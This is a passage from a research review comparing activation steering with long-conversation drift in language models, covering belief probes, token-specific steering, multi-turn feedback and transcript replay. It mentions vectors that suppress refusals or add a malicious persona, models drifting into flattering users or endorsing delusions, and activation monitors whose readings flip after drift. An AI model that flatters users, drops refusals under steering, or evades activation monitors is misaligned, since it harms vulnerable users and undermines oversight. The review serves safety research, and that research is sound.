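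It is also unclear what kind of belief the examples change. Berczi and colleagues report early signs that the model sometimes shows awareness that it is imitating someone. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used the same method with historical figures such as Darwin. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. The biographical facts changed what the models said but had little effect on what the probes read. So the belief in the formula is probably about which character is speaking, not about what is true. If drift ever leads a model to represent a user's delusion as fact, a vector that reproduces the role might not reproduce that drift.

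Sturgeon and colleagues also found that models can behave similarly even when their internals have changed by different amounts. One version of Llama 3.3 70B, trained thoroughly to be a historical character, defended that character's false beliefs in 62% of challenges. Another, trained on bad medical advice, defended harmful falsehoods in 56%. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, the probe readings moved by 0.12 in the first model and 0.28 in the second. The comparison is rough because the models defended different claims.

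### Looking for the belief in the activations

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for the belief directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements by one of three personas and then prompted it for another statement. They had already computed a vector for each persona by averaging activations from a separate set of statements, much as one makes a steering vector. They then described each new activation as a mixture of the three vectors, with weights that add up to one.

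With no statements in the context, each persona had a weight of about a third. With 128 statements, the correct persona had a weight of 0.95. Yan and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. An accumulating belief should produce this pattern, and the result shows that context can move activations along directions like those used for steering. But they did not steer these models, and they list doing so as future work.

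Yan and colleagues did intervene in small transformers that they had trained from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to work out which of three biased dice had produced a series of rolls. As the rolls accumulated, the weight of the correct die rose in close agreement with Bayes' rule. When they replaced the dice's weights with random ones, the model's predictions moved towards those that the new weights implied. The mismatch, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

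In these small models, context and intervention act on the same variable, which controls the output. Comparable evidence is missing for personas in chat models, and two details limit how far this result carries over to them. Yan and colleagues overwrote the weights that the context had produced, whereas ordinary steering adds a constant on top of them. Also, small models they trained on a wide range of tasks handled unfamiliar tasks in directions almost at right angles to those for the main training tasks. If a long conversation leads a chat model into an unfamiliar role, a vector made from familiar personas might miss the change entirely.

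The two groups may also have studied different variables in Llama 3.1 8B. Yan and colleagues read the persona weights at layer 6, while Bigelow and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 12. The persona weights at layer 6 may feed into whatever the vector changes at layer 12. Testing this would require changing those weights and checking whether the yes-or-no answers change to match. Even if they do, a steered model could differ from one that had read the examples, since a vector can move a belief as intended while disturbing other things. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports such side effects from steering a model's predictions of random numbers.

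## Whether steering and context produce the same internal states

A steered model and a drifted one can give the same answer even when their activations differ in almost every respect. Comparing the activations directly is hard because a drifted reply and an ordinary one contain different words, and much of any activation reflects the word the model is processing.

To get around this, a tester can hold the reply fixed. The model reads a reply from turn fifty twice, once after the whole conversation and once after only the user's last message. The difference between the two readings is the context-induced shift:

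> context-induced shift on token *i* = activation on token *i* after the conversation − activation on token *i* without it

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, define the same difference for instructions. A model writes a reply under an instruction, such as "flatter the user", and then reads that reply without the instruction. Because the reply's words are the same both times, any change in the activations comes from the instruction.

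In a conversation, a reply that mentions "your sister's offer" makes little sense without the turns that introduced the sister, so part of the shift will come from missing information rather than drift. For the second reading, the tester could put filler text as long as the missing turns before the reply, which would at least remove the effect of length.

### When the shift reduces to a steering vector

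Heyman and Vandeputte state two conditions under which an instruction does exactly what a steering vector does. The first is that the shift lies along a single direction z on every token:

> shift on token *i* = cᵢ × z

The second is that the shift has the same size on every token, so all the cᵢ equal one number c. The shift is then c × z everywhere, which is the same as adding the vector z at strength c.

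The second condition clearly fails. In flattering replies by Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction changed the activations strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others. The largest changes were on sentence markers and on what Heyman and Vandeputte call "branching points", where the reply could go on to flatter more or less. They saw similar patterns for other traits and models.

Suppose the activations in a four-token reply shift by 4, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.7 along one direction. A steering vector made by averaging these shifts adds 2 to every token, which matches the average but is off by at least 1.7 on each token. A long conversation probably shifts tokens just as unevenly. If a chatbot that has become someone's confidant gives them a soup recipe, the history should have little effect on the amount of salt but a large effect on the sentence after the recipe.

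The effect of an instruction also varies across layers. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing except on the first few tokens of the question, and these layers alternated with more active ones. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier research had chosen for steering was the last strongly active layer or the one just after it. The usual steering layer therefore seems to be close to the point where an instruction has had most of its effect.

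### How much of the gap token-specific steering closes

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that varies its strength from token to token. The strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's activation, with negative results set to zero. They trained the weights and the steering vector on successful replies to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those produced by the instruction. For comparison, they trained vectors with a constant strength in the same way.

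The table gives average trait scores out of 100 for malice, flattery and making things up. The overall strength of each steering method was set so that its replies were as coherent as those given under the instruction.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
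| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With steering at one layer, varying the strength by token closed 28 to 54% of the gap between the trained constant vector and the instruction. Steering at every layer made a bigger difference, and constant vectors then did about as well as token-specific ones. Steering may therefore not need to copy the uneven pattern across tokens to stand in for these traits, as long as it acts at every layer.

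Formatting instructions, such as asking for a certain number of sections, were harder to imitate. For several kinds, training barely reduced the mismatch with the activations that the instruction produces, which suggests that the first condition also fails and the change doesn't lie along one direction. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method covers single instructions, not full system prompts. A fifty-turn conversation differs from a single instruction even more than a system prompt does.

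### A yardstick for closeness

To measure how closely steering reproduces the internal effect of an instruction, Heyman and Vandeputte used a relative error:

> relative error = size of (instruction's shift − steering's shift) ÷ size of the instruction's shift

An error of 0 means a perfect match, and an error of 1 means steering came no closer than leaving the model alone. The error was also computed between different instructions that ask for the same trait. This shows how much difference is normal, since even those instructions don't produce identical activations.

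By this standard, token-specific steering at all layers came closer to the instruction's effect than other instructions for flattery did, from layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards. Steering at a single layer had an error above 1 at that layer, meaning it was further from the instruction's effect than no steering, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly recovers by moving the effect of a constant push to the appropriate tokens.

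The error at the steered layer may look worse than it is. The formula is for single tokens, and if the error is also averaged token by token, the tokens that the instruction barely changes will dominate the average. In the four-token example, the average error per token is about 7. Dividing the total mismatch by the total shift gives 0.68 for the same vector, which is better than no steering.

### Why no text reproduces a steered state exactly

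In April 2026, Mishra and colleagues published a proof that steering almost surely never produces exactly the same activations as any text, however close it comes.

A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the set of all possible prompts is countable, meaning they could be listed in order, shortest first. At a given layer, the activation on each prompt's last token is one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points that prompts can reach are therefore also countable, and a countable set of points has no volume. Adding a random vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

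Steering vectors aren't random, though. Experimenters compute them from the model's own activations, so they might conceivably lead from one reachable point to another every time. To exclude this, Mishra and colleagues treat the model's weights as the random part, since developers set them randomly before training. For any two prompts, they consider

> g(weights) = squared distance between the steered activation on the first prompt and the natural activation on the second

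This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One setting of the weights where g is not zero rules out the first case, and the paper constructs such a setting for any pair of prompts. The probability of a match is therefore zero for each pair, and because there are only countably many pairs, the probability of any match is also zero. An earlier result by other researchers implies that training doesn't undo this.

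An experimenter could still choose a steering vector that produces, on one token, an activation that some context could also produce. The steered and unsteered activations would then almost surely diverge on the next token, because the same vector would have to produce an exact match again.

The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so a steered activation and a natural one could in principle round to the same values. Mishra and colleagues found no sign of this in a version of Llama with heavily rounded weights.

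### What the proof leaves open

A result about exact matches does not show whether near matches exist. For comparison, fractions are also countable. Adding a random number to ½ almost surely gives a number that is not a fraction, but there is always a fraction within a millionth of it.

Real prompts have a maximum length, so their activations can't come arbitrarily close to every point, as fractions do on the number line. But there are enough possible long conversations to cover the space finely if their activations were evenly spread. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ conversations of 20,000 tokens. Spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, the prompts would give about one position per dimension, while the conversations would give 10²⁵. Real activations are nowhere near evenly spread, so this doesn't show that some conversation comes close to a given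 steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness for future work.

A stand-in also shouldn't have to reproduce the activations exactly. The proof builds on an earlier one showing that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations. Leaving out one comma in turn three would change the activations at turn fifty, though perhaps only by a tiny amount. Two drifted conversations that no reader could tell apart would therefore fail the same test that steering fails.

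### Distance and behaviour in small models

Mishra and colleagues also ran experiments on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusals and one that adds a malicious persona. In the first experiment, a program searched the whole vocabulary at each position for the token whose natural activation matched the one observed, in order to reconstruct the prompt. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones.

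When the program took the nearest token at each position instead, it usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with small deviations. The model behaved normally when given this recovered prompt, so the text nearest to a steered state did not produce the steered behaviour. But the program only considered prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not have found a long conversation.

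In the second experiment, the researchers placed up to 64 example exchanges showing the steered behaviour before a question. They then measured how far the model's activations on a steered reply, with these examples in context, were from its activations on the same reply with steering and no examples. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B behaved more like its steered version, but the distance grew. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly, if at all.

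They conclude that steering and examples produce similar behaviour by different means, and that describing both as changes to one belief is useful but misses this difference. The two views are still compatible, because very different activations can give the same odds of an answer.

The growing distance is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an activation starts at (1, 1) and steering moves it to (3, 1), a distance of 2. The examples move it to (3, 6). They have produced exactly the change that steering produces, in the first number, but the activation is now 5 away from the steered one instead of 2. In general,

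> distance² = (shift along the steering vector − amount of steering)² + (rest of the shift)²

Any added text contributes to the second term through its topic, wording and length. Testing whether the examples brought the model closer to the steered state would require comparing them with ordinary exchanges of the same length. If the ordinary exchanges increased the distance more than the examples did, the examples would have moved the model towards the steered state relative to other text. Mishra and colleagues report no such control, and their only baseline is the reply without examples.

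In a simpler example from their preliminary experiments, Llama 3.2 1B copied a steered reply word for word on request, but its activations on those words did not match the steered ones, so matching text is weak evidence of matching internal states. For a much simpler behaviour, answering in German, Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, found text that moved the activations closer to the steered ones and mostly reproduced the behaviour.

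### A comparison with matched text

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, June 2026) includes the kind of control that was missing. Its prompts contain ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. One version pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", while the other uses the same words but shuffles the pairs. Both versions have the same length and vocabulary, so the difference between their activations reflects whether the examples demonstrate the task.

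Shih and colleagues then tried to restore the correct answer on shuffled prompts by changing the activation on the last token. The table shows how much each change increased the model's preference for the correct answer, compared with copying the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones.

| Change on the last token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
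|---|---|---|
| Copy from the correct prompt, chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Copy from the correct prompt, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its effective size | 54% | 82% |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change at that layer. The state that correct examples produce there had almost no effect by itself, so steering did not restore that state.

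The likely reason is that attention keeps adding information from the examples to the last token at every later layer, whereas a vector added once has to make up for all of those contributions. This would also explain why single-layer steering overshot at its own layer in Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements, and why steering at all layers worked much better.

In Llama, only the right vector worked, but in Qwen, several other vectors of the same length worked at least as well, including one for a different task. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from adding a large vector in any of several directions. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, and they steered only a single token. A persona vector added on every token may need to be much less extreme.

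In the same study, one internal edit did work as a substitute. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the activation on a written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the visible text. The model's next state followed from the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. The right answer depended on that move, which the edit did not contain, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a certain answer.

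In the first version of the task, an ordinary steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, so the resulting behaviour looks fairly similar from outside. But only 6 to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the successful edit used.

### Matching what later tokens read

Later tokens have access to a conversation only through attention, so steering could also imitate context by changing the output of attention. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that this imitation can be exact in a restricted setting, which is one attention head at one layer with all other activations held fixed. Under a mild condition, adding the right vector to an existing token gives the same attention output as adding a new token to the prompt.

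A small example shows how. Before attention scales its weights to sum to one, suppose an existing token has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the rest of the context has a weight of 4 and a value of 1. A new prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6. With it, the output is

> (4×1 + 1×2 + 3×6) ÷ (4 + 1 + 3) = 3

Steering can instead change the existing token so that it does both jobs, with a weight of 4 and a value of 5:

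> (4×1 + 4×5) ÷ (4 + 4) = 3

The condition is that some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value, so that steering can adjust the two separately.

The match holds for the token whose attention is being computed. Another token has a different query, which changes the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu show that the resulting error is at most proportional to the distance between the new query and the set of queries for which the match holds. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error grew with this distance. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens being imitated, which suggests that steering may imitate tens of thousands of tokens poorly.

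The constructed vector also depends on the particular prompt and context, and it points only partly in the same direction as an ordinary steering vector. A single vector that suits all the heads in a layer may not exist. The proof therefore shows that steering and context can have the same effect on one step of the computation, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that they are equivalent when a model writes freely.

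Because of this result, they tested prefix steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector only on the last token of the prompt, or on that token and the next few. Across four models and five tasks, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It even influenced the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

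Besides being convenient, this method is attractive as a stand-in because, once the steering stops, the model continues from its own text as it does in a conversation, with no vector distorting each new activation. The experiments don't show whether the effect persists afterwards through the altered stored states or through the words the model has already written.

### Straight lines and curved ranges

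Steering moves an activation in a straight line, but the activations a model produces naturally may lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other.

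The researchers moved activations from one day to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, either along the loop or along a straight line, as a steering vector does. Along the loop, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in between. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, words other than days sometimes became more likely than any single day. Across four tasks involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural range than those along the straight line.

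Steering could imitate partial drift poorly if the drift follows a curve. Suppose a conversation moves a model's activations along a half circle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), passing through (0, 1) halfway. A steering vector from the start point to the end point, applied at half strength, would move them to (0, 0), which is not on the curve. Comparing only the projections on the first axis would miss the difference, because both are 0.

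It is unknown whether personas lie on curves like this. Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the model's next word, in tasks where the order of the answers was known beforehand. They list refusal and flattery among the concepts still to test.

### The sameness a stand-in needs

Steered and drifted internal states don't have to match if the goal is to estimate how often a drifted model flatters people or refuses requests. For a monitor that reads activations, the states must agree in the directions it reads, and probably on the same tokens, but the total distance between them doesn't matter.

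Claiming that steered and drifted behaviour have the same cause requires a functional match, as in the experiment with the edited states. The steered model should respond to new input as the drifted model would. If a user pushes back, asks for a recipe or mentions a worried relative, both models should change their behaviour in the same way. A vector that adds flattery regardless of what the user says would fail this test, even if it produced activations very close to the drifted model's.

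We also need a realistic standard for how closely a steered state should match one produced by context. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison between equivalent instructions offers a model. For drift, the standard would be how much internal states differ between conversations that led to the same behaviour by different routes. If ten conversations each made a model equally uncritical, they would still shift its internal state on the same reply in somewhat different ways. A steered state within that range would be as good a match as another real conversation. None of these studies measured the shift from a long conversation, so we don't yet know how wide that range is.

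## What steering does over many turns

Some tests need only a single steered reply, but others need a whole conversation, for example to see whether a flattering model leads its user to confide more. Over a whole conversation, the steering vector may not have the same effect at the end as at the start.

### Feedback and a constant push

In drift, each reply becomes part of the transcript, so a slightly warm reply to a lonely user can draw a warmer message and then a warmer reply. Ko and Geiping cite the writer nostalgebraist, who argues that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. If so, one reason to expect this loop is that the model's earlier replies would help determine which character it plays.

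Steering needs no loop, because the vector stays on whatever the user says. But the steered replies enter the transcript too, so a steered conversation has this feedback as well as the push. A very simple model of the two is

> warmth of next reply = g × warmth of last reply + push

Warmth is measured from its usual level, which is set to zero, and g is how much of a reply's warmth carries over to the next reply, including through the user's message. The table uses g = 0.5 and a push of 1.

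| Reply | Push at every reply | Push at the first reply only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 2 | about 0 |

A tester who chose the steering strength on single replies would get twice the intended warmth by reply 10. With g = 1, the warmth would keep growing by 1 per reply under constant steering, and the effect of a single push would never fade. In drift, the pushes come from the conversation and vary from message to message. If they stay similar and g is small, the change levels off quickly. This fits the coding sessions in which Ding and colleagues found that drift appeared early and did not accumulate.

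### How the push builds up in stored token states

Steering also affects later tokens through the stored token states. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) explain that a change to one activation spreads to later layers and later tokens. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector at layer 15 for every token. Layer 16 computes each token's key and value from the shifted activation, and the software stores them. When the next token reaches layer 16, its activation already includes the vector, and attention adds some of the shift stored for the previous token. The same happens at each later layer. Belitsky and colleagues warn that small changes can compound into "oversteering".

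Zhu and Zhu worked out how pushes on different tokens combine in one attention head. Steering many tokens has roughly the same effect on the head's output as steering one of them more strongly:

> strength on one token = strength on many × (attention to all steered tokens ÷ attention to that one)

If 128 tokens receive equal attention and each is steered at a strength of 0.1, steering only one of them would take a strength of 12.8 to have the same effect. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the strength calculated this way matched the attention head's output better than the other strengths tested.

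The push stays limited as the conversation gets longer because an attention head returns an average of the stored values, not their total. Suppose each layer's attention passes on a tenth of the average push. After ten layers, the push on a steered token has grown to about 2.6 times its original size if all tokens carry the vector, and to 1.8 times if half do. With 50-token questions and 300-token replies, steered tokens make up 86% of the conversation by the end of the first reply. Rereading steered states should therefore have most of its effect almost immediately. If replies are still getting worse at turn 20, the text of the conversation is a more likely cause. This is only a rough argument, since real layers can also cancel part of a push.

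By the same calculation, if only 4% of the tokens carry the vector, the other tokens receive about 6% of the push. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measured this kind of spillover directly, using a vector that made Qwen3-1.7B double-check its mathematics less often. The vector had the same norm as the activation it was added to, but Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks. Vitenko then ran the same 789 finished answers through the model with and without the vector.

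Right after a steered break, the vector changed the probability of the next token by a median factor of 793. It could affect all the other tokens only through the stored states, and for those tokens the median factor was 1.00 (no change), with 99.1% of factors between 0.8 and 1.2. Steering a few tokens, even very strongly, evidently has little effect on later ones. This doesn't hold for steering every token, which made the output incoherent after a few turns in earlier work that Vitenko cites.

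Shih and colleagues added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into its own task representation, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases the effect disappeared, unless they subtracted the vector late in the network (from about block 22 in Qwen and block 18 in Llama). So in most layers, steering probably affects later tokens more through the added vector itself than through anything the model has computed from it, whereas a conversation leaves no externally added vector in the stored states.

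### What remains when the push stops

Prefix steering, which stops after the first few tokens, can still shape the rest of a reply. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a request for drug synthesis steps. The model began with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. The word "Sorry" alone might explain why, since a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

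Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found that whether an effect persists after steering stops depends on the behaviour. Steering a single neuron made a model switch from English to Chinese, and it kept writing Chinese after the steering stopped. A switch from addition to multiplication mostly reverted. Liu attributed the persistence to the generated text, which is plausible because a few sentences of Chinese are a strong cue to continue in Chinese. By this reasoning, warmth might persist because it shows in every sentence, whereas one piece of bad advice might not lead to more.

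But stored states can hold information that the text doesn't. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model reasons in blocks and writes a short summary after each one. Later tokens can attend only to the summary, but the model computed the summary's stored states while it could still see the block. Recomputing those states from the summaries alone lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, although the text was identical. A steered reply could likewise affect later turns through its stored states, even if its wording looks ordinary.

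### Twenty turns with the vector on

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) kept the vector on for 20 turns. It steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or negative art criticism, in 30 conversations per method. The user's follow-up questions were the same in every conversation. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply counted as usable if it scored at least 1 on both. The table gives percentages of replies, averaged over the first three turns and then over the last three.

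| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Xenos and colleagues' vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Neither | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Both common methods failed. With the ordinary vector, the concept appeared as often at the end as at the start, but the prose broke down into repetition. With the system prompt, the prose stayed fluent but the concept faded, much as assigned roles fade in long conversations. A model that has drifted away from the Assistant stays fluent while its character changes, so a model steered with the ordinary vector would be a worse stand-in at turn 20 than at turn 1.

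Repetition feeds back through the text, because a phrase that already fills the context is easy to continue. This is consistent with the rough argument that the stored states alone shouldn't cause a decline over 20 turns. But Xenos and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the text from that of the stored states, and they mention the stored states when describing the decline.

Adding a constant vector does not inevitably cause the collapse. Xenos and colleagues' own vector is also constant, but they removed the directions in which other concepts vary more than the target does. The incidental differences in topic and style that an ordinary vector carries may therefore cause much of the collapse. The steering strength could also matter, since Xenos and colleagues tuned it on the first turn only. Because the user's questions were fixed, the test leaves out how a reply changes what the user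 says next, which is the half of the feedback loop that matters most for a lonely or deluded user.

The effect of a prompt can fade much faster than it did here. In a ten-turn test in *DIAL* (2026), a concept requested only in the first turn scored 0.64 in the second and 0.20 by the tenth, close to the 0.16 of a model with no steering. *DIAL* also trains a small steering module, whose overall score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. Training the module with a few unrelated earlier turns before half of the requests kept its score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. The effect of steering vectors made from replies deep in a conversation might also last longer, since those replies follow earlier turns too.

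### A direction that changes its meaning

Even a coherent push may not do the same thing at turn fifty as at turn one. Lampinen and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with both possible answers, read its activation on the word "yes" or "no", and trained a classifier to separate factual answers from false ones. The classifier amounts to a direction in the activations, and each answer gets a score along it. For each question,

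> margin = score of the factual answer − score of the false answer

If a conversation changes the scores from 3 and −2 to −1 and 2, the margin falls from 5 to −3, and the classifier now identifies the false answer as the factual one.

A few exchanges about "opposite day", in which the user asks for reversed answers, were enough to make the margin negative. The classifier might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so for the remaining experiments Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training data. It then had to recognise factual answers even when the model was reversing them.

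They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explained the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly afterwards.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
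| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | not reported | 0% |

The internal margins also stayed roughly the same for generic questions and became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. A tester who checked the direction only on general science questions would conclude that it still worked.

Several comparisons suggest that the change depends on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious, but much less than after the conversations. Reading about a claim apparently has far less effect than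 having made it in earlier turns. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs in any deeper sense.

Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that biographical facts about a historical figure barely moved similar probes, even though the model spoke as that figure, possibly because Gemma's conversations discussed the tested claims directly. Model size may also matter. In the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model showed somewhat weaker changes than the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed few, so experiments on small models could understate the problem.

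For the steering test, Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, this time from the token just before the answer. Adding it in a fresh chat made the model more likely to answer "yes". It had about the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made the model more likely to answer "no".

This reversal conflicts with the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which each unit of steering strength adds a fixed amount *a* to the log odds regardless of context. After the chakras conversation, *a* would have to be negative. The formula may still hold for short question-and-answer contexts like those it was fitted to. From one reversal and one non-reversal, a tester can't tell how common the problem is or predict when it will occur. The reversal also doesn't show that the factuality direction controls the model's answers, because Lampinen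 and colleagues steered at a different token from the one where they measured factuality.

### Models that recover from steering

Sometimes a steered model interrupts its reply to correct a mistake. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while a vector pushed it towards human body positions. It started describing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The steering was still on, and the second attempt included an irrelevant law of optics.

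The model explicitly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% of all replies it also improved on its first attempt. Four smaller models did this in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 attempts.

To look for a mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 internal features whose activity differs depending on whether a reply matches its question. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happen without them.

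The model's own off-topic text seems to be the main trigger for restarts. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of replies that had later recovered, removed the vector, and let the model continue from them. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and its answer improved in about 95% of those. With the vector still on, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases, and its answer improved in about half of those. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the vector makes restarts rarer and less successful.

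On-topic text explains only part of the improvement after a correction, though. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic passage to continue, the quality of the continuation rose from 8.7 to 30.4 out of 100, compared with 54.5 after the model's own correction. The wording of a correction may keep the model on topic better than ordinary prose does, or the act of correcting may trigger some other process inside the model.

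Nobody seems to have counted how often drifted models correct themselves without being asked, but there is reason to expect it to be rare. An explanation of probability that describes body positions plainly fails to answer the question, whereas in drift each reply suits the message before it, as when Qwen praised a user who was looking for praise. To notice the drift, the model would have to compare its latest reply with how it behaved at the start, and nothing in the user's last message prompts it to.

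The closest evidence comes from a correction that a user requested. Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The factuality margin on chakra questions moved back towards correct answers but did not fully recover, and the margin on generic questions unexpectedly got worse. Short reminders can also restore a drifted model's usual answers, but someone has to send them.

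A steered model successfully recovers in only 3.8% of replies, but recovery could matter more in a long conversation. If each of fifty replies had that chance independently, 86% of conversations would contain at least one successful recovery. The correction would then stay in the transcript and influence later replies. A flattery vector would probably trigger fewer recoveries than a vector for body positions, because a flattering reply can still answer the question. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of replies. Giving a drifted model the same instruction would be a simple way to test whether it can recognise its own drift.

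### Replaying a stored conversation

Replaying a stored conversation avoids the problems of a constant push because it uses no steering vector. A model that rereads its own transcript also writes its next reply from essentially the same internal state as in the live conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose replay because running a separate long conversation for every test question would have taken too much compute. Producing fifty stored conversations of fifty turns takes 2,500 replies, but each test question then needs only one more reply per conversation.

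Replaying transcripts from another model is less certain to work. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by holding the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed. The factuality margin flipped much as it had in the replay. This is encouraging, but it comes from one conversation and one kind of measurement.

In coding, the source of a transcript affects how much a model drifts. Ding and colleagues found that sessions from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI in the same model. The sessions also differed in their users and tasks, so the model that wrote the replies may not explain the difference. Still, a tester who replays only one kind of transcript could easily misjudge how far a model drifts in use.

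Replaying a recorded conversation also can't show how a fix would change the rest of that conversation. If a fix makes the fifth reply less flattering, a live user might write something different at turn six, and the drift might never develop. In a replay, turns six to fifty stay as they were. Replay therefore suits monitors and fixes that act only on the next reply, and it probably underestimates fixes that work by stopping the feedback loop between user and model early.

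### Steering to write the transcript, then removing the vector

A tester can also combine the two methods by steering the model while it talks to a user and saving the text. The tester then removes the vector and has the unmodified model read the conversation from the beginning. McKenzie and colleagues did a version of this within a single reply when they gave an unsteered model off-topic openings.

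When the unmodified model processes a transcript generated with steering, it computes every activation from the text alone. One objection to steering is that it puts the model in states no prompt can reach, but this doesn't apply here because the transcript is itself a prompt that produces these states.

The tester can vary the words and the stored states separately, which gives four conditions.

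| Earlier replies written | Stored states computed | What can influence the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| With the vector | With the vector | Steered words and steered states |
| With the vector | Without it | Steered words only |
| Without the vector | With the vector | Steered states only |
| Without the vector | Without it | Neither |

In all of these conditions, the program adds no vector to the next reply. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses the third condition to study whether a model can detect an earlier intervention. The researchers steered Qwen-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, removed the vector, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Because steering did not change the text of the first exchange, the model could not infer the answer from that text.

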